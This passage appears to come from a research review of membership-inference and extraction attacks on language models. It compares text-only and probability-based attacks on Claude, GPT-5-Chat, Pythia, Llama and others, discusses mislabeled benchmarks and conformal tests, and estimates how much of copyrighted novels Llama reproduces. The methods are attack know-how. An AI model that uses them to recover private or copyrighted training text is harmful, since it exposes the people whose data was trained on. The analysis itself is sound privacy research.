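In WikiMIA-25, the members are all much older than the non-members, which makes them easier to predict even for a model that didn't train on them. Log-probabilities measure predictability more precisely than samples do, so they would help an attacker separate old texts from new ones even if the model had memorized nothing. The rise from 0.853 to 0.937 may therefore reflect better detection of a text's age, with no improvement in detecting membership.

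A shift can also make the gap between exact-probability and text-only AUC look larger. Suppose that members' and non-members' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose also that sampling adds random noise with the same variance as the scores. The total variance doubles, so d shrinks by a factor of √2. An AUC of 0.95 with exact probabilities then falls to about 0.88 with text only, a gap of 0.07. An AUC of 0.55 falls to about 0.535, a gap of 0.015, even though the attacker has lost the same information in both cases. A dataset that is easy because of its dates will therefore tend to show a larger drop in AUC with text-only access than a dataset without a shift.

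Results for LLaMA-65B suggest that a date shift can change which of two attacks performs better. On WikiMIA-24, which has a large date shift, Hallinan and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.74 for the loss and 0.64 for their text-only coverage score. On their Hard set, which pairs old and new versions of the same articles, the loss fell to 0.57 while the coverage score stayed at 0.64. Since the model and the attacks were the same, the simplest explanation is that much of the loss attack's lead on WikiMIA-24 came from the age of the texts. The coverage score's higher AUC on the Hard set does not make text-only access an advantage, because anyone with the probabilities could also sample text and compute the coverage score.

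MIMIR has no comparable date shift, because its members and non-members both come from the Pile, but its filter introduces another difference between them. Yi and Li used the version that removes non-members sharing many seven-word sequences with the training data. The loss attack scored 0.664 on MIMIR's Wikipedia texts with Pythia-6.9B, about what Duan and colleagues found after applying their one-sided filter. *Leak It* (2026), which also ran text-only attacks on MIMIR, reports that overall membership results fail a blind-baseline control. The gap of 0.034 on MIMIR is therefore no more reliable as a measure of lost membership information than the gap on WikiMIA.

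Two findings depend less on the membership labels. Exact probabilities measure how predictable a text is to a model better than a few samples do, and word-by-word sampling recovers much of that measurement. Measuring how much membership information an attacker loses with text-only access requires member and non-member texts that differ only by chance.

### Comparisons on cleaner splits

The closest test for pretraining data is by Hallinan and colleagues, who attacked Pythia using 1,800 texts from the Pile's training and test sets. Across the four models they tested, AUCs were 0.53 or 0.54 for their coverage score and 0.54 to 0.56 for the loss. With about 900 texts from each set, the standard error is around 0.014, so the two attacks are hard to tell apart. The reference-model attack did better as the model grew, reaching 0.62 on the 12-billion-parameter version, where the coverage score was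 0.54. The 0.08 gap is probably real, but it reflects both access to the target's probabilities and the use of a second model. The texts also came from MIMIR, although the low scores suggest its filter made little difference in this sample.

Yi and Li and Niu and colleagues did not test SimMIA or WPMIA on a checkpoint split like the one in CheckMIABench. Six attacks that use log-probabilities or weights all scored close to 0.5, or chance, on that split, so a text-only attack could hardly score much lower. Measuring how much losing access lowers scores there would require a stronger attack with good reference models.

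The evidence is cleaner for fine-tuning data, where researchers can choose which texts the model trains on. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, fine-tuned the open-weight model Mistral-7B on film reviews and on news articles. They prepared 1,000 extra texts, or canaries, and used a coin flip to decide whether to insert each one 12 times or leave it out. The first attacker could see the model's probabilities for any text. The second saw only a synthetic dataset, as large as the original, that the model had generated from fixed prompts. The second attacker counted pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and checked whether the pairs in a canary were unusually common. Both attackers compared their results with those from four reference models.

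| Canaries | AUC with probabilities | AUC with generated text only |
|---|---|---|
| Real film reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| Improbable machine-written reviews | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| Real news articles | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| Improbable machine-written news | 0.996 | 0.654 |

The canaries included in the training data were chosen at random, so a difference in dates between members and non-members can't explain these gaps. Meeus and colleagues estimate that a canary would have to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as vulnerable to an attacker who sees only text as it is to one who sees the model's probabilities.

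The gap would probably be narrower for a customer of a commercial API, who could send the model the first half of a canary and ask for the rest. The text-only attacker in this experiment could not choose any prompts, so the result applies better to a company that publishes synthetic data and keeps the model private.

The gap between the two attacks also depended on the canaries. As Meeus and colleagues made the machine-written canaries less probable, the attack that used probabilities kept improving, while the text-only attack improved at first and then declined towards 0.5. The model had memorized the least probable canaries best, but it rarely produced similar text when asked for an ordinary review. A test with improbable canaries would therefore show a much larger disadvantage for text-only access than a test with ordinary ones, even with the same model architecture and training method.

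In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of access above the text-only level, again with randomly chosen members. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for three passes over the training data with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones. The attacks had to separate 512 members from 512 non-members in each of three datasets.

| Information used | News | Chatbot conversations | Medical exam questions |
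|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.648 | 0.530 | 0.600 |
| Size of the gradient for the new parameters | 0.669 | 0.546 | 0.600 |
| Probabilities for the whole vocabulary (Min-K%++) | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| Min-K%++ compared with the original Llama 2 | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |

Using the gradient as well as the loss improved the attack only a little, even though the gradient requires the weights. Probabilities for the whole vocabulary helped much more, as did the original model, which anyone can download and use as a reference that has not trained on the fine-tuning data. A company that fine-tunes a closed model and sells access to it gives attackers neither these probabilities nor the original model. Ran and colleagues did not run a text-only attack, so their experiment can't be combined with the others to show the whole range of access, from generated text to full weights, on one model.

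### Running the open model under the closed model's restrictions

The researcher can't see Claude's token probabilities, but she can attack Llama without using the ones it provides. To compare the two fairly as services, she therefore has to attack Llama under every restriction that applies to Claude and report the result beside Llama's full-access result on the same texts.

The tests differed in their prompts as well as in access to probabilities. Yi and Li told the commercial models to return only the next token, without quotation marks or extra text, because those models normally answer a user instead of continuing a passage. They did not give this instruction to Qwen3-8B. The version they tested was a base model, which continues text without being asked. Comparing Qwen3-8B's score with a commercial model's therefore mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the prompt.

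The researcher should use a chat version of Llama and send it the same instruction she sends Claude, with the same message format and sampling settings. If Claude reasons before every answer and accepts only a temperature of 1, she should test a Llama-based model that also reasons first, at that temperature. If no comparable open-weight model can reproduce a restriction, she should report it as a remaining difference. She should measure text in words for both models, even though she knows how Llama splits text into tokens. She should also put the same known non-members before the text she is testing.

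The query budget also has to match, because a text-only attack's AUC can rise considerably with the number of samples per word, as WPMIA's did. A researcher who can afford only ten samples per word on Claude should take ten on Llama, even though more would cost almost nothing. Reporting both requests and generated tokens also helps. In one of Niu and colleagues' tests, SaMIA and WPMIA each generated about 21,000 tokens per text, but SaMIA did so in 34 long continuations and WPMIA in more than 6,000 short replies, so a limit on requests would restrict WPMIA far more.

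Suppose that, at the same FPR, she now identifies 10% of the presumed members on the restricted Llama, compared with 30% with full access and 8% on Claude. Most of the original difference between Llama and Claude disappears when she has the same access to both. If the labels are sound and a blind baseline on the same texts scores near chance, she can say that the two services leak about equally under this attack. The 30% figure still applies to the downloadable model, since anyone who downloads it has full access.

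The results on open-weight models don't support adding the 20 points that Llama lost to Claude's 8% and concluding that an attacker with Claude's weights could identify 28% of the members. On the 128-word WikiMIA texts, ReCaLL's AUC was 0.286 higher than SimMIA's on LLaMA-13B, 0.142 higher on Pythia-6.9B and 0.078 lower on OPT-6.7B. If the gap on one open-weight model can't predict the gap on another, even with the same texts and attacks, it can't predict the gap on Claude, whose size, training data and post-training are all unknown to her.

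## Membership tests on commercial models

Two groups have run text-only attacks on recent commercial models, both with the benchmark WikiMIA-25. Yi and Li published results for SimMIA in January 2026, and Niu and colleagues followed in September with WPMIA. These are the WPMIA results for 32-word texts, with ten samples per word:

| Model | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat (closed) | 0.910 | 67.3% |
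| Pythia-6.9B (open-data) | 0.890 | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 0.782 | 36.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 0.663 | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B (open-weight) | 0.659 | 23.0% |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gaps between the three closed models. Their scores are about 0.12 or 0.13 apart, and the standard errors run from 0.02 for GPT-5-Chat to 0.036 for Claude. If the scores were read as a privacy ranking, OpenAI's model would leak the most, Google's would leak less, and Anthropic's would leak no more than a small model that anyone can download.

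But the results for the two open models make the ranking hard to believe. Pythia-6.9B scores only 0.02 below GPT-5-Chat, yet six attacks with far more access did no better than chance on smaller Pythia models when Wang and colleagues split the training data at a checkpoint. Qwen3-8B comes last, but ReCaLL, which uses exact probabilities, scored 0.910 on it with texts from the same benchmark, the same as WPMIA's score on GPT-5-Chat. Qwen3's low score in the table therefore reflects the limits of WPMIA more than any property of Qwen3, and the same may be true of Claude's.

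### The age of the texts

Neither paper reports a blind baseline for WikiMIA-25, so readers can't tell how much of any score comes from the gap of more than eight years between members and non-members.

Both papers also attacked Pythia with the original WikiMIA, whose non-members date from 2023, so the Pythia results give some idea of how much the choice of texts affects the scores. The table shows AUCs for Pythia-6.9B on 32-word texts.

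| Attack | WikiMIA | WikiMIA-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.635 | 0.730 |
| ReCaLL | 0.861 | 0.961 |
| WPMIA, ten samples per word | 0.683 | 0.890 |

Both columns use the same Pythia weights, and Pythia finished training before any of the non-members existed. The member articles differ between the columns, and some may be easier to identify. Still, all three scores rose by about 0.1 or more with newer non-members, which suggests that much of the success on WikiMIA-25 comes from the age of the texts.

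*From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) tested one part of this effect by deleting every year from the original WikiMIA texts. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.59 for Min-K%++, from 0.69 to 0.62 for the loss, and from 0.96 to 0.84 for the paper's own attack. Deleting words also damages the sentences, which may explain part of the drop. Names and events still reveal a text's age without the years, so the remaining scores may still partly depend on dates.

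### Training cutoffs

Yi and Li presume that texts about events from March to September 2025 are non-members. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that is safe only if the training data ended by February 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives February as the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" but July 2025 as its training data cutoff. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, the first date marks the period the model knows best, while the second covers the training data more broadly. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* also gives July. The software news site InfoQ (2025) reported that the public web data ended in February. If so, the later data may have come from other sources. But if Anthropic collected Wikipedia articles between March and July, some of the presumed non-members are members.

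Wrong labels of this kind pull the AUC towards 0.5. Suppose that 42% of the presumed non-members were in Claude's training data and scored like the other members. An attack that would reach 0.782 with correct labels, which is Gemini's score, would then reach

0.58 × 0.782 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.66

which is Claude's score. Claude could be exactly as easy to attack as Gemini and still look much safer. Outsiders don't know the real share, and it may be zero.

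Training cutoffs can also affect scores when every label is right. Pythia's training data dates from 2020 and Qwen3 is a model from 2025, so text about the people and events of 2025 differs more from Pythia's training data than from Qwen3's. This may partly explain why Pythia's AUC is 0.23 higher.

### Chat models, refusals and filters

The commercial models, unlike the base models Pythia and Qwen3, had to be instructed to return only the next token, and this instruction may change what the samples measure. A base model samples from its next-word probabilities, so a word with a probability of 0.3 turns up in about three samples out of ten. A chat model asked to name the next word may give its best guess nearly every time, so the same word might turn up in all ten samples or in none. The attack is then more like a test of whether the model can guess the word. A model that knows a lot about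 the events of 2015 would do well on the members even if it had never trained on those articles.

Ten samples are plenty for a model that almost always gives the same word, but far too few for one that spreads its replies over hundreds of words. On the original WikiMIA, WPMIA's AUC for Pythia was 0.16 lower with ten samples than with a hundred. Neither paper makes this comparison for a commercial model, so using only ten samples may have lowered Claude's score more than GPT-5-Chat's, or the other way round.

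Refusals can also distort the scores. WPMIA keeps only the first word of each reply, so if Claude answered "I can't continue this text", the attack would record "I" as Claude's prediction. Enough refusals spread over both groups of texts would push the AUC towards 0.5, however much the model had memorized. If an output filter blocked only passages from the training data, WPMIA would treat the refusals as bad predictions and score the blocked texts as non-members, even though they were all members.

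Niu and colleagues needed 236,940 requests per model and counted 238,649 to 241,492 responses, including retries, so at most about 2% of requests failed. They do not report how many replies were refusals, which usually arrive as ordinary replies rather than as failed requests.

### Two papers, two rankings

Niu and colleagues also reran SimMIA on the same benchmark. The table compares their AUCs with the original ones for SimMIA and its exact-match version, SimMIA*. The TPR at an FPR of 5% is in brackets.

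| Model | SimMIA, original | SimMIA, rerun | SimMIA*, original | SimMIA*, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.867 (51.3%) | 0.605 (6.2%) | 0.808 (37.2%) | 0.657 (6.2%) |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.757 (21.2%) | 0.833 (37.2%) | 0.902 (71.7%) | 0.906 (73.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 (29.2%) | 0.741 (28.5%) | 0.774 (32.7%) | 0.757 (30.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.749 (4.4%) | 0.630 (6.2%) | 0.629 (5.3%) | 0.632 (2.7%) |
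| Pythia-6.9B | 0.850 (8.8%) | 0.888 (47.8%) | 0.906 (30.1%) | 0.881 (37.2%) |

Claude is the easiest of the five models to attack in the original SimMIA results but the hardest in the rerun. A hospital choosing a model on this basis would avoid Claude if it relied on the original results and prefer it if it relied on the rerun.

Sampling error doesn't explain the disagreement over Claude. Even if the two groups drew entirely different texts, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.044, and the gap of 0.262 is about six times as large. The gap of 0.076 for GPT-5-Chat is less than twice its standard error, so chance could have produced it. Yi and Li's paper also gives a second text-only AUC for GPT-5-Chat, from a test of how much extra access helps. At 0.820, it is 0.063 above the figure in their main results for the same attack, model and benchmark.

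There are several possible causes of the gap for Claude:

- The groups may have drawn different samples of 240 texts from the benchmark.
- They may have placed different non-members in front of the texts. When Yi and Li varied these on Pythia, SimMIA's AUC ranged from 0.583 with the least similar non-members to 0.777 with the most similar.
- They may have used different sampling settings, or handled refusals and badly formatted replies differently.
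- The service may have changed. Yi and Li used a fixed version of Claude, but Niu and colleagues don't name the version they used.
- One group's code may contain an error.

The papers don't give enough detail to decide between these. The other text-only attacks don't help either, because the two papers report identical figures for SaMIA and PETAL, to the last decimal. SaMIA relies on random samples, so a fresh run would be very unlikely to reproduce every figure. Niu and colleagues probably took those rows from the earlier paper.

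Yi and Li's result bears on the doubt about Claude's training cutoff. If 42% of the presumed non-members scored like members, even an otherwise perfect attack could reach an AUC of only about 0.79, so a score of 0.867 would be very unlikely. The rerun's score of 0.605 leaves that much mislabeling possible. The disagreement between the two scores therefore also affects how far anyone can trust the labels.

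The TPRs are another reason not to rank models or attacks by AUC alone. On Qwen3, SimMIA's original AUC of 0.749 came with a TPR of 4.4%, which is worse than guessing. WPMIA had a lower AUC, 0.659, but identified 23.0% of members. On Pythia, SimMIA's two AUCs are fairly close, at 0.850 and 0.888, but its TPRs are 8.8% and 47.8%. In a test this small, a few unusual non-members can change the TPR a lot.

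### The labels an attacker needs in advance

Niu and colleagues tested how much WPMIA depends on correct labels for the seven members and seven non-members it places before each text. They used Pythia-6.9B and 32-word texts from the original WikiMIA.

| Texts placed in front | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.848 | 27.9% |
| One text swapped between the groups (2 of 14 wrong) | 0.798 | 15.8% |
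| Three texts swapped (6 of 14 wrong) | 0.487 | 6.1% |
| Shuffled labels (8 of 14 wrong) | 0.481 | 5.1% |
| Correctly labeled texts from GitHub | 0.565 | 8.1% |
| Synthetic texts | 0.753 | 14.8% |

With shuffled labels, the attack does no better than guessing. Swapping just one text from each group into the other cuts the true positive rate almost in half.

Niu and colleagues conclude that WPMIA relies on a meaningful contrast between members and non-members. But in WikiMIA the members are also older than the non-members, so swapping them mixes up the dates as well as the labels. WPMIA, like ReCaLL, may therefore be responding to the age of the texts.

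A test in Yi and Li's appendix supports this suspicion. On WikiMIA, the non-members that SimMIA normally adds are Wikipedia articles about events in 2023. Yi and Li replaced them with non-member Wikipedia texts from MIMIR, which Pythia had not trained on either. The AUC fell from 0.701 to 0.513 on 32-word texts and was also close to 0.5 on longer ones. The replacements were not all about events, which may have contributed to the drop. Still, if the attack needed only similar texts that the model had never seen, the replacements should have worked much better.

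Shi and colleagues found something similar with ReCaLL. Its average AUC for OLMo 2 on their matched test sets was 0.46, and on a set of school mathematics problems it was only 0.10. The added problems acted as worked examples and made the members easier to predict, whereas ReCaLL relies on members becoming harder to predict.

To run WPMIA on Claude, the researcher with the doctor's paragraph would therefore need seven case reports that were in Claude's training data, seven similar ones that were not, and the date when Anthropic stopped collecting data. She would also need many more labeled reports to find a threshold with a low FPR. Niu and colleagues suggest that a developer who cooperates with an audit could supply verified examples. Otherwise, they suggest using public texts from before the cutoff as likely members, and newly written private documents or texts published after the cutoff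 as non-members.

New private documents can safely be treated as non-members, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that a particular old case report was in the training data. Comparing old reports with new ones would also confound membership with age, so the attack might flag the doctor's paragraph only because she wrote it years ago.

Synthetic texts avoid the need for verified examples. The attacker has another model write passages resembling the text under test and uses them as non-members. For members, the attacker gives the target model partial descriptions of well-known events and uses its completions, assuming they reflect what it learned in training. This worked fairly well on Pythia, though the TPR was about half that obtained with correct labels. Niu and colleagues did not report results with synthetic texts for the commercial models.

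### Fine-tuning a commercial model to get certain labels

Outsiders can know some of a closed model's training data for certain if the developer lets them fine-tune the model. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, used this approach with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and four open-weight models. They collected security news, fiction, film and television data, and synthetic medical records. They split each dataset in half, fine-tuned the models on one half and kept the other as non-members.

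GPT-4 then wrote four multiple-choice questions about each text. If the fine-tuned model answered at least two correctly, the attack classified the text as a member. A model that guessed at random among four options would get at least two right 26% of the time, so this rule can misclassify many non-members as members.

On the three datasets without medical records, the average AUC was 0.950 for GPT-4o and 0.832 for Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model. OpenAI's rules prevented Chen and colleagues from fine-tuning GPT-4o on the medical records. They tried instructions and output filters as defenses, which lowered the attack's success but did not eliminate the risk.

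The labels are much better than those in WikiMIA-25, and here a closed model scores higher than an open one. But the models differ greatly in size, and fine-tuning through OpenAI's service may not match fine-tuning on a tester's own computer. Like other fine-tuning tests, this one can't show how much GPT-4o retained from its original training.

OpenAI is closing this route by phasing out fine-tuning for its own models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027.

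### Retired versions and newer models

Yi and Li list the exact model names they used. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini, they chose dated snapshots, which are fixed versions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-Chat, they had only an alias, a name that the developer can reassign to an updated model. Two tests of GPT-5-Chat a few months apart could therefore have reached different models.

Nobody can settle this through the standard API now. OpenAI shut down the GPT-5-Chat alias on July 23, 2026, about two months before Niu and colleagues published their scores for it. OpenAI says it will shut down GPT-4.1-mini, the closed model on which Yi and Li measured the value of log-probabilities, on January 14, 2027. Anthropic promised to keep Claude Haiku 4.5 available until at least October 15, 2026, which has passed. Anyone who has downloaded Pythia or Qwen3 can keep using them, so errors in tests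 on open models are much easier to find.

Researchers can't simply apply the same test to newer commercial models. Claude Fable 5's training data extends to January 2026, after every event in WikiMIA-25, so all the presumed non-members could be members.

No published test appears to cover the pretraining data of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The evidence comes from earlier models, some of them much older. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026), which tests models that accept images as well as text, still used GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, both with training cutoffs in 2023. Access also differed between these two closed models, since GPT-4 returned some token probabilities and Claude 3 Haiku returned none.

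Cost may be one reason for the lack of newer tests. Anthropic charges ten times as much per token for Claude Fable 5 as for Claude Haiku 4.5, so repeating the $240.70 test by Niu and colleagues on Fable 5 would cost about $2,400, plus the charge for the thinking tokens it generates before each of some 240,000 one-word replies.

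## Extracting training text from open and commercial models

Extraction means getting a model to output a training text word for word, or nearly so. It seems to avoid the problem of unequal access, because anyone who uses a model can read its output. Suppose the researcher sends Claude the first half of the doctor's paragraph and the reply contains the second half, including the patient's age, the dose of colchicine and a spelling mistake the doctor made. She can see the match without the model's probabilities, and she can run the same check on Llama.

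A match doesn't always show that the model trained on the text. If the second half were "and the patient made a full recovery", a model that had never seen the paragraph might write the same words. Extraction therefore needs a baseline for predictable text, just as a membership score does.

### When a match counts as evidence

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction. A model has memorized a text if its weights store the text in some form. Extraction happens only when the model outputs the text, and a model may have memorized texts that no practical prompt makes it output. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to count an output as extraction, because shorter matches are too often coincidences.

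Even a long match is not evidence of memorization if the prompt reveals the text. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 50-token Wikipedia passages. It exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages written after its training cutoff. Someone who tested only the passages from the training data could have mistakenly reported an extraction rate of 70%.

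The same thing can happen with a more serious method. One existing test counts a text as memorized if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model output it. Using a slightly relaxed version of this test on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found such a prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about the shots you don't take. They also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training cutoff. That prompt contained several words from the remark.

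A test can also combine short matches with prompts that leak the target text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuned models, reported that some models could reproduce 85–90% of a book. According to Cooper, each prompt contained a detailed summary of the passage the model was supposed to recall. The test collected 100 outputs per passage, or roughly 100 times as much text as the book. It removed five-word runs that were also in the prompt, then counted any remaining five-word run that appeared anywhere in the book. If an output contained "two cups on the table" and the phrase occurred six times in the book, all six occurrences would count.

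Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction, but objects to the 85–90% figure because nobody ran the same procedure on books the models could not have seen. If the procedure also "recovered" 60% of a new novel, most of the figure would come from ordinary English and the summaries, whereas a result of 2% would mean the figure was mostly sound.

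### A threshold set by non-members

Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of check into a statistical test. The tester collects N texts that the model can't have trained on, called controls, and chooses them in the same way as the texts under suspicion, with the same source, format and length. The tester then runs the same extraction procedure on everything. Each text gets a score for how readily the model generates it, such as the exact probability of its second half given its first half. For each suspected member, the tester calculates a conformal p-value:

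p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small p-value means that almost no control was as easy to generate as the suspected text. The tester chooses a target false positive rate α in advance and claims memorization only if p is no larger than α. This is the same as requiring the suspected text to score strictly higher than the Kth-highest control score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down.

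Suppose the researcher tests the doctor's paragraph on Llama, using 19 case reports published after Llama's cutoff as controls. The doctor's paragraph has a probability of 10⁻³⁵, the highest-scoring control has 10⁻³¹, and the other 18 have 10⁻³⁸ or lower. One control scores at least as high as the paragraph, so p = (1 + 1)/(19 + 1), or 0.10.

At a target of 10%, K is 2 and the threshold is 10⁻³⁸, so she can claim that Llama memorized the paragraph. At 5%, K is 1 and the threshold rises to 10⁻³¹, so she cannot. At 1%, K is 0 and no score would be high enough, because p would be 1/20 even if Llama were certain to output the paragraph.

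With N controls, the test can certify a false positive rate no lower than 1/(N + 1). Certifying 1% takes at least 99 controls, and 0.1% takes at least 999.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. If the paragraph is a non-member, its score must behave like one more draw from the control scores, so that it is equally likely to land in any of the 20 ranks. Its chance of landing in the top two is then 2/20, which is the guaranteed 10%. The scores don't have to follow any particular distribution.

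The conformal test explicitly assumes exchangeability, which is hard to achieve with texts from different dates. If the new case reports are harder to predict just because they are new, as in WikiMIA, the threshold will be too low, and the actual false positive rate will be higher than the certified one.

Undetected training data among the controls causes the opposite error. For example, a report published this year may quote an older one that Llama was trained on. The quotation will score high and raise the threshold, so the test will miss some real memorization.

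The certified rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the researcher might have drawn. If she draws 19 controls independently and uses the highest score as her threshold, the certified rate is 5%, but in about one draw out of 20 the true rate will be above 14%. With 5,000 controls and a certified rate of 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues calculate that the true rate will be between 0.032% and 0.205% in 95% of draws. The guarantee also covers only one text at a time. If the researcher tests 5,000 paragraphs at 0.1% and none is a member, she should expect about five false claims. Because the test compares different texts on one model, it doesn't give the false positive rate that Zhang and colleagues ask for, which concerns one text across many retrained models.

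The test is useful for comparing models because it works at any level of access. On a service that returns only text, the score can be the number of times in 100 attempts that the model outputs the second half exactly. Most texts will score zero, and the test counts a tied control as if it had outscored the suspected member. If the model never completes any of the 99 controls but completes the doctor's paragraph once, p is 1/100. The researcher can set separate thresholds for Claude and Llama at the same false positive rate, using controls newer than both models' cutoffs. The test is equally valid on both, but it will usually detect less on Claude because 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻³⁰.

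### Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2

Cooper and colleagues ran the test on the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 members from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ended, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or the next 50.

They scored the passages in two ways. The first score is whether the model's output matches the passage under greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely token. The tester needs to see only the text for this. The second is the exact probability of the ending, which takes more access to compute. The last row of the table shows the share of members above the threshold minus the certified false positive rate.

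| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Certified false positive rate for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Members above that threshold, minus the false positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token endings, the model reproduced 377 of the 5,000 members and 91 of the 5,000 controls. Adding one to the 91 and dividing by 5,001 gives the certified rate of 1.84%. This is about 24% of the rate for members, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. All 377 passages were in the training data, but reproducing ten tokens of a passage is weak evidence that the model memorized it.

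With 50-token endings, the model reproduced 37 members and one control, which contained older text that the model had trained on. The model reproduced a ten times smaller share of members than with 10-token endings, but almost all of those reproductions are evidence of memorization.

A tester who sees only text identifies fewer members than one who sees exact probabilities. With 50-token endings, greedy decoding identified 0.74% of members. Exact probabilities identified 2.74% before subtraction, nearly four times as many, still at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The newest Claude models don't allow even greedy decoding.

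The difference in dates between members and controls probably matters little for the 50-token results. A model trained on other text about 2022 might predict the next few words of an article about that year, but it is unlikely to predict 37 words exactly. That training could explain more of the difference in results between members and controls when the endings are 10 tokens long.

Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. Removing those 12 raised the share of members that counted as memorized, after subtraction, from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting, a certified rate of 0.02%. Two teams testing equally leaky models could therefore report results that differ by a factor of seven just because one checked its controls more carefully.

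### One novel and two figures for Llama

Cooper and colleagues also measured how much of particular books Llama 3.1 70B had memorized. They paired four books from Books3, a collection of copyrighted books known to be in Llama's training data, with newer books by the same authors, published after Llama's training cutoff.

Cooper and colleagues slid a 100-token window along each book in small, overlapping steps and, at each position, calculated the exact probability of the last 50 tokens given the first 50. They removed passages in the newer book that quoted earlier sources. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama has memorized well. After removing these passages, they rounded the highest probability in the newer book up to the next power of ten and used it as the threshold for the older one.

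| Book in the training data | Newer book used as the control | Threshold | Share of the book memorized | Share at least 100,000 times above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
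| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Almost none |

A probability as small as 10⁻²¹ can still be evidence, because it is the product of 50 token probabilities. A passage reaches it if the model gives each correct token a probability of about 38% on average (strictly, the geometric mean). Passages with a higher probability than this covered more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*, but no passage of original prose in *The Secret of Secrets* exceeded it.

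These thresholds don't guarantee a particular false positive rate, because each comes from the single highest-scoring passage in one control book and the overlapping windows are not independent draws. The books in each pair also differ in how much other people had written about them before Llama's cutoff. This difference could push some passages of *The Da Vinci Code* just over the threshold, as in Zhang and colleagues' Harry Potter example, but it is a poor explanation for the 55.6% of the book that exceeds the threshold by a factor of at least 100,000.

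Someone who can only sample text would recover much less of the novel. If a passage has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker has a 95% chance of seeing a passage within 100,000 attempts only if p is at least 0.00003, which means an average probability of about 81% for each token. Passages this likely cover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ from the original. For a passage at the threshold of 10⁻²¹, the same chance would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

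The same model and novel yield 68.5% or 12.3%, depending on whether the tester can read the probabilities or has to wait for the words to appear in the model's output. The 68.5% figure is an estimate of leakage from the weights. The 12.3% figure is closer to leakage through a service, although it assumes a permissive one that gives the attacker 100,000 attempts at every 50-token passage, each starting from the 50 tokens that precede the passage in the book. At about a dollar per thousand requests, the rate Niu and colleagues paid on Claude Haiku 4.5, one passage would cost roughly $100.

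A third kind of access, between the other two, is control over how the model chooses its words. This makes it possible to run a beam search, which keeps many promising continuations at once and discards the rest. Using about as much computation as 20 ordinary samples per passage, a beam search recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. It also found some passages that would probably not turn up in 100,000 samples. The commercial APIs don't offer this control.

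Cooper and colleagues propose counting a text as "extractably memorized" only if its score passes the threshold and the model would almost certainly output it within a stated number of queries. This would make results for closed and open models easier to compare. Comparing a text-only result for Claude with Llama's 68.5% would make Claude look safer even if its weights stored just as much of the book. It would be fairer to compare it with Llama's 12.3%, or better still, with a new result for Llama under Claude's restrictions.

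### Completing text that was not in the training data

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to extraction as evidence. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents.

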